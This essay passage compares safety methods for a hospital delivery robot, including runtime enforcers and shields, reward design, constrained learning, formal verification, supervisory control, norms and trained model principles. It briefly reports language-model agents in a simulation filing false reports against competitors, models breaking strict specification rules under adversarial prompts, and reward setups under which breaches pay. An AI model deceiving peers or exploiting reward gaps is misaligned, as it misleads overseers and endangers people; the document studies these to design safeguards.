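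This compensates for the shortage of tests, but the estimate is only as accurate as the model's evaporation and failure rates. Ink & Switch warns that nothing guarantees that simulations represent the real world. Its worked examples are a gas supply chain, truck maintenance and chip manufacturing, and none of them requires predicting how a frightened patient will move.

### The case for layers

Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative". Both researchers come from dependability engineering, the discipline behind the safety of aircraft and nuclear plants. Its three strategies are to avoid faults, tolerate them, and recover from failures. Avoiding faults requires a thorough understanding of how a component works, which they consider infeasible for machine learning at present. They therefore recommend surrounding AI components with simpler guards, some of which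 engineers can verify by conventional methods.

For the hospital robot, the outermost guard could be a bumper that cuts power to the motors on contact. The enforcer, with its laser scanner, would be the next layer in, and the navigation software, with its cameras, would be the innermost. If the cameras and the scanner each miss one person in a thousand and their errors are independent, both will miss one person in a million. But if the scanner also misses a tenth of the people the cameras miss, both will miss one person in ten thousand. The hospital therefore has to test the sensors together on the hardest cases, such as a patient lying under a dark blanket.

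Guards that need to recognize people often depend on machine learning themselves, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. They suggest using different kinds of sensors and software, and limiting the conditions in which each has to work. They also warn that many disasters happen even though every component works as specified, because the designers drew the boundary of the system too narrowly. A small example is the man with the walking frame who falls while trying to get round a stationary robot.

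Layers and proofs work well together, because the simplest guard is usually the easiest to verify. The main disagreement is over how much to rely on a formal model of the world. If a hospital robot bruises somebody, the hospital can withdraw it and correct the fault. Bloomfield and Rushby say this kind of recovery isn't directly applicable where a failure would be irreversible, as with an engineered pandemic. The case for requiring proof in advance is strongest for such failures, but the models it needs are also weakest there.

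## Safety contracts compared with other ways of specifying behaviour

Instead of using a safety contract, the hospital could reward its robot for fast deliveries and penalise close passes, have engineers prove the whole navigation program correct, fine the supplier for every breach, or choose a robot whose language model has learned a set of written principles. Four questions help to compare these options: what must somebody write down, what must somebody model, what does the approach guarantee, and what are its drawbacks?

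For a contract with an enforcer, engineers write clauses and assumptions, and model how the robot moves and how fast people may move. They don't need to model the controller. If the model is right and the enforcer works, the robot never breaches the contract. The drawbacks for the hospital are the expense of the model and the time the robot spends waiting for people who would not have stepped in its way.

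### Rewards and penalties

With a reward, the designers assign points to each outcome, and the robot learns by trial and error how to collect the most. Nobody has to write a model of the patients, although most training takes place in a simulator that contains one.

Suppose a shortcut through the waiting room saves a minute, which is worth 1 point, and a breach of the clearance clause costs 100 points. If the shortcut leads to a breach with probability p, its expected value is

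1 − 100p

This is positive whenever p is below 0.01, so a robot that maximises its reward takes any shortcut whose breach probability is below 1%. If the probability is 0.5%, the robot gains an average of half a point per shortcut. At 20 such shortcuts a day, it breaches the clause about once every ten days, and this behaviour is optimal under the reward.

A penalty of 10,000 lowers the threshold to 1 in 10,000, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. Large penalties for rare events are also hard to learn from. The robot would need about 30,000 shortcuts without a breach before it had good evidence that the shortcut was worth taking.

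*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of calculation to test published reward functions for self-driving cars. It compares a trip that reaches its destination, a trip that crashes halfway, and a car that stays parked. If these earn 10, −90 and 0 points, driving is worth the same as staying parked when 90% of trips succeed (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0). Such a reward would favour driving for any car that crashes on fewer than one trip in ten.

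They could calculate these values for nine reward functions, one of them for a racing video game. Seven scored the crash higher than the parked car. None required safer driving than their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The designers who described their methods had all adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably, which can hide a badly chosen penalty.

A heavy penalty can also teach an agent early in training that all driving is too risky, so it stays parked and never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value during training. This is reasonable in a simulator, but a robot in a real corridor would also need a shield.

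Rewards are still useful for choosing among safe behaviours. The clearance clause gives the robot no reason to prefer a three-minute route to a ten-minute one.

### Limits on average cost

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, designers measure safety with a cost that is separate from the reward. The algorithm looks for the way of acting that has the highest expected reward while keeping the expected cost at or below a limit d. If each breach adds 1 to the cost and d is 0.01 per delivery round, the robot may commit at most one breach per hundred rounds on average. The hospital can therefore state the breach rate it will tolerate instead of guessing a penalty.

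But an average doesn't limit what happens in any single round or to any one group of patients. If a tenth of the rounds go to the children's ward, the robot could commit a breach in one of every ten rounds there and none anywhere else, and still meet the limit of 0.01. Many algorithms also give less weight to later costs. With a discount factor of 0.999 for each 0.2 s control cycle, a breach ten minutes into the round counts about 5% as much as one at the start.

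*ProSh* (2025) includes a tiny world model in which a limit on average cost allows an action that a classical shield would block. The best way to act within the average limit of 0.5 starts with that action, but the shield would block it because one of the paths that can follow costs more than 0.5. The shield is needlessly strict if the cost is battery wear, but the hospital should want the action blocked if the cost is injured patients.

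Constrained training and shielding work well together. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a limit on expected cost "a soft statistical statement", and notes that constrained training can make unsafe proposals rarer while a shield stops those that remain. With fewer unsafe proposals to stop, patients would experience fewer sudden stops.

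### Proving the whole controller correct

Engineers can also write a complete formal description of the controller and its surroundings, then use it to prove whatever they want to know about the system. These proofs can establish much more than a safety contract does, including that the medicine eventually arrives.

*Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant* (Webster, Dixon and colleagues, 2014) applies model checking to Care-O-bot, a household robot that follows 31 rules, such as lowering its tray when the tray is raised and empty. The model includes these rules, the house and a resident who might watch television, change rooms, send the robot somewhere or do nothing. The model checker explored every possible sequence of events in this model and verified, for example, that the robot eventually goes to the kitchen whenever the resident sends it there. This is a liveness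 property, which an enforcer can't guarantee just by blocking actions.

The formal properties are narrower than they sound. The kitchen property requires that the robot eventually *believes* it is in the kitchen. The medicine property requires that at 5 p.m. the robot comes to believe the medicine is due, but not that it reminds the resident. The model also leaves out the navigation software, so none of the proofs covers collisions.

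Each of the four proofs took between 20 and 31 seconds on a laptop, but used 10 to 12 of its 16 gigabytes of memory. If somebody adds a rule, the team has to update the model and run all the proofs again. That takes little work for 31 readable rules but a great deal for a neural network that engineers retrain every week. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that engineers can use *falsification* instead, which is a search for inputs that make the controller violate its specification. It is good at finding faults, but failing to find any does not prove that the controller meets its specification. A failed model check is more informative because the checker produces a complete example of a run that goes wrong.

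In Event-B, another formal method, engineers start with a very simple model, perhaps recording only whether the robot is in a patient's room and whether it has permission. They add doors, sensors and motors in stages, and prove at each stage that the more detailed model still has the properties of the simpler one. Process algebras instead describe the robot, the lift and the doors as processes that exchange messages. They are good for finding deadlocks, such as a robot that waits for the lift to open while the lift waits for the robot to request a floor.

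### Supervisory control

The theory closest to shields is *supervisory control*, a branch of control engineering whose foundations Ramadge and Wonham laid in 1987. It concerns systems that move from one event to the next, such as a factory with robots and conveyors. A supervisor watches the events and disables those that could lead to trouble.

*Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a coffee machine that can grind and brew in any order. Customers press the button whenever they like, so pressing it is an *uncontrollable* event. The supervisor can disable grinding, brewing and pouring. The two acceptable recipes are to grind once and brew twice, or to grind twice and brew three times. After the first grind, the supervisor leaves both grinding and brewing available, because either could still lead to a proper cup. After the second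 grind, it disables grinding.

A shield computed from a safe set works in much the same way. People's movements are the uncontrollable events, and both methods block an action only when necessary. In both, a problem that has any solution has a single most permissive one.

A supervisor can disable events but can't make them happen. It can forbid the hospital robot to accelerate but, unlike a post-shield, can't order it to brake. In the corridor game, the robot changes its speed once for each step the person takes. Supervisory control has no turns, and the environment may always act first, as *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* (2025) points out. A person could therefore take any number of steps before the robot brakes, unless the engineers add clock ticks to the model.

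Unlike an ordinary shield, a supervisor in supervisory control must also be *non-blocking*, which means that it always leaves the system able to finish its task. Suppose a storeroom door locks behind the robot and nobody can open it again. A shield for the clearance clause lets the robot drive in, because a robot alone in a locked room cannot endanger anyone. A non-blocking supervisor keeps the robot out, because it could never deliver the medicine from there.

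This is still weaker than a promise to deliver. The supervisor lets the robot in if a nurse *might* open the door, even if no nurse ever comes. The benefit is that the supervisor can permit another minute's wait every time, because it only has to keep the delivery possible. No single most permissive shield exists for eventual delivery.

Programmers can already combine this theory with contracts. *Integrating discrete controller synthesis into a reactive programming language compiler* (Delaval, Rutten and Marchand, 2013) describes a language in which each component can have a contract with an assumption and a property to enforce. The programmer describes what the tasks can do and specifies, for instance, that two of them must never run at once. The compiler computes the most permissive controller and turns it into ordinary code that makes tasks wait when necessary.

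### Norms that an agent may break

A *social law* is a rule that designers give to all agents in advance, such as "keep to the right in corridors". If every robot follows it, the robots avoid each other without negotiating. The traffic contract in *Rules of the Road* works like this.

*Normative systems* are more flexible. Their designers write down obligations, prohibitions and permissions, usually with a sanction for violations. An agent can break a norm and be held accountable afterwards. Making a violation impossible, as an enforcer does, is called *regimentation* in this field. Regimentation isn't always better, but it clearly is for the clearance clause, because a fine can't undo an injury such as a broken hip.

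Breaking a rule is sometimes the right thing to do. *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that briefly drives on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. In the hospital, a team with a resuscitation trolley may need the corridor when the only free space for the robot is an empty patient room. An enforcer that requires a nurse's permission would keep the robot in the team's way. Under a norm, the robot could enter the room and record why. The reason affects what should happen next, because a car that speeds because its map shows the wrong limit needs a repair, while one that speeds to avoid an accident may not. The hospital can write exceptions into the clause for the cases it foresees, but it won't foresee all of them.

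In other cases, no agent could promise to comply every time. In *Electronic Business Contracts between Services*, Miles, Oren and colleagues describe contracts that software services can read, agree to and monitor. Their main example is an engine manufacturer that maintains aircraft for several airlines. If two aircraft need servicing at once and the manufacturer has staff for only one, it can't be on time for both, so a contract that forbade all delays would be unrealizable. The manufacturer therefore promises to meet the preferred time in at least 90% of cases, pays a penalty for each delay, and must complete every service within a maximum time.

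The contract also has a warning state called "danger", which begins when 5% of services have been late. Over 200 services, the manufacturer may be late 20 times, and the warning comes after 10 late ones. The manufacturer can then move staff to the airline whose contract is at risk. A contract that recorded only whether a breach had occurred would not give this warning.

Some violations become visible only after an agent has acted. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, describes an invented case in which software agents negotiate over an office building's electricity. On a hot afternoon, the grid's agent asks the building to use 120 kW less. The building's agent proposes to cool the rooms less, and a model predicts a peak of 27.5°C, give or take 1.2°C. A verifier blocks the plan because the temperature could reach 28.7°C, above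 a fixed ceiling of 28°C. A milder plan, with extra cooling beforehand, has a predicted peak of 26.7°C, or 27.9°C at worst, so it goes ahead.

The parties instead settle the building's carbon budget later from meter readings, with sanctions for an agent that keeps exceeding it, because one afternoon makes little difference to the budget and the forecasts are poor. Ghoroghi's test for the temperature ceiling is a good general one. Regimentation is justified when the harm is immediate, falls on people who can't renegotiate, and can be checked in the time available. Even then, the verifier blocks only commands, so the room may still overheat if the model is wrong.

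Another weakness of sanctions is that they work only on agents that respond to them. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that earlier researchers knew how their agents would react to a penalty because they had built them, but possibly nobody knows how a language model would react. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), designers of language-model agents rely less on monitors that impose fines and more on agents that check their own plans against their instructions.

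Agents can also misuse the sanctions. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated groups of language-model agents that could report each other for breaking rules, with immediate removal as the penalty. Misaligned agents filed false reports against their competitors. In two of the three simulated settings, the system removed well-behaved agents almost as quickly as bad ones. It worked better when it tracked each agent's reliability and penalised repeated false reports more and more heavily.

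Sanctioning a person or a company usually makes more sense than sanctioning a robot. In Boissier, Bonnet and Tessier's *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Rights and Duties of Autonomous Agents* (2012), Gros, Tessier and Pichevin discuss sanctioning the manufacturer of an armed robot, if it was negligent, or the person who decided to deploy the robot. The robot itself needs repair, and punishing it would make no sense. A hospital could likewise fine its supplier when a robot delivers late, giving the supplier a reason to improve the robot.

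### Lists of permitted actions

An authorisation policy for the hospital robot might allow it to use the service lift, allow it to open the pharmacy door between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., and forbid it to enter the isolation ward. A program checks each request against the policy and refuses anything the policy doesn't allow. Nobody has to model the patients, and a ward manager can read the whole policy in a few minutes.

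A contract states what must remain true rather than which actions are permitted. This matters when the effect of an action depends on the situation. "The robot may drive at up to 1.0 m/s in the corridor" is a sensible permission, but it allows the robot to drive straight at a patient. The policy's author could add conditions about distance and speed, but to get them right, they would have to work out the braking formula, in effect computing a shield by hand.

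Permissions also fail when several requests draw on the same limited resource. Ghoroghi notes that every permitted command in a building leaves less spare capacity for the next one. Suppose a hospital lift can carry 400 kg and the policy allows robots of up to 250 kg to use it. Two 250 kg robots each have permission to enter, but together they overload the lift by 100 kg. The contract clause "the total load is at most 400 kg" prevents this, as long as the enforcer can determine the load already in the lift.

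Contracts and policies are closely related. A pre-shield gives the robot a list of permitted actions, just as a policy does, but an algorithm computes the list from the contract and updates it at every step. A hand-written list is enough when the permitted actions don't change with the situation. For example, the isolation ward is off limits whatever the robot's speed or distance from a patient.

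### Principles trained into a model

Many situations fit no clause in the contract. A frightened patient may ask the robot to stay for a while, or a child may want to ride on it. A controller built on a language model can handle such cases if its training has taught it good principles. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document called a constitution, and OpenAI has the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the Model Spec as "a north star" that OpenAI is bringing its systems closer to.

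Designers do not have to formalise such principles or model the agent's surroundings, and the principles apply even in situations the designers did not foresee. Training makes good behaviour more likely, but it does not rule out bad behaviour in any single run.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow their own makers' behaviour specifications. They wrote 20 prompts for each statement in a specification, collected a model's answers, and had a model from the same company judge them. Anthropic's models complied in 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. Some prompts were deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would see fewer failures.

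Faults in the documents caused some of these failures. One of OpenAI's principles required models to help prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice and a disclaimer, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which might have saved a life. A badly worded principle can miss its purpose, as a badly written contract clause can.

In *BMMS* (2026), Rhodes and Singer looked separately at strict rules, which the documents express with words such as "must". They tested each rule with four prompts, from a direct request to an adversarial one. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, broke OpenAI's strict rules in 58 of 160 tests (36%). Claude Haiku broke Anthropic's strict rules in none of 88 tests, and Claude Sonnet broke them in 3 of 87.

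This comparison exaggerates the gap between the companies, because OpenAI's document was harder to follow. The two Claude models failed about 19% of the tests on OpenAI's strict rules. Failure rates also depend on the judge. GPT-4o's was 22.5% with one alternative judge and 42.5% with another. Newer models do better, though GPT-5.5 still broke OpenAI's strict rules in 32% of tests, compared with 41% for GPT-4o on the same prompts. Today's best models are newer still and probably more reliable.

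Even a perfect test score is weak evidence that a model will obey a safety clause. Haiku passed all 88 tests, but if they were independent, they would only support an upper bound of 3.3% on its failure rate with prompts of that kind. Enforcement doesn't depend on such an estimate for the actions the enforcer checks. Ghoroghi regards trained principles and runtime rules as complementary, and observes that "no polity has ever relied on good character alone". A robot with good principles would rarely need its enforcer, and would behave better in situations the contract doesn't cover.

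### Choosing and combining

The answers to the four questions are as follows:

| Approach | What somebody writes | What somebody models | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety contract with an enforcer | Clauses and assumptions | The robot's motion and the limits on people's movement | No breach in any run, if the model is right and the enforcer works | Building the model, waiting for people |
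| Rewards and penalties | Points for each outcome | Usually a simulator for training | Nothing about a single run | Tuning the points, breaches that pay |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | A reward, a cost and a limit | Usually a simulator for training | At best, an average cost within the limit | Training, breaches within the limit |
| Complete verification | The controller and every property wanted | The controller and its surroundings | Every proved property in every run of the model | A new proof after each change |
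| Supervisory control | Forbidden sequences and finished tasks | All possible events | No forbidden sequence, and a task that can still be finished | Large models, no power to force an action |
| Norms with sanctions | Obligations, prohibitions and penalties | How agents or their owners respond to penalties | No prevention, only consequences for detected violations | Monitoring, disputes, harm already done |
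| Authorisation policy | Permitted actions | Nothing, for simple lists | No action outside the list | Foreseeing every situation |
| Trained principles | Principles in ordinary language | Nothing | Nothing about a single run | Training and testing |

No single approach suits everything the hospital wants from its robot, so it should choose one requirement at a time:

- If a breach would cause serious harm and a program can prevent it in time, write a clause and enforce it. The clearance from patients belongs here.
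- If the answer depends only on the action, the place or the time of day, use an authorisation policy, as for the isolation ward.
- If a violation is tolerable, occasionally right or visible only afterwards, use a norm with a sanction. The supplier might pay a penalty when more than 10% of deliveries are late.
- If no program could decide whether the robot complied, rely on trained principles and have staff review complaints. "Be kind to anxious patients" is a requirement of this sort.
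- If the requirement is only a preference between safe behaviours, such as a shorter route, put it in the reward.

These methods can all run on the same robot, provided that the enforcer acts last, just before commands reach the wheels, so that no reward, permission or principle can override the clearance clause.
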